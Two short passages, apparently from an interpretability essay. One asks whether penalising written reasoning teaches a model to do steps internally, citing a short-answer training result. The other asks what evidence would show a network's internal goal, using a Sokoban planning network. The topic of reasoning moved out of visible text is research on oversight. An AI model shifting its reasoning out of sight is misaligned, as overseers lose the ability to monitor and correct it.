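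Gradually increasing a penalty on written reasoning could provide similar help. A model might first learn to do one step internally instead of writing it out, then two. No study here measured whether this happens. Lorup found that the model trained on short answers got more hard problems right than the original when both had written the same amount. It may have learned to write more useful text, or to do more computation between tokens. Looking inside both models at the point where each settles on an answer could help distinguish these explanations.

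Finding a plan inside a network also doesn't show what the network's ultimate goal is. When Bush and colleagues changed the route, the Sokoban network still put the boxes on the targets, so they had changed the means but not the end. Evidence of an internal objective would require more, such as finding where a network represents its goal, changing that representation, and seeing the network make new, competent plans for a different goal.
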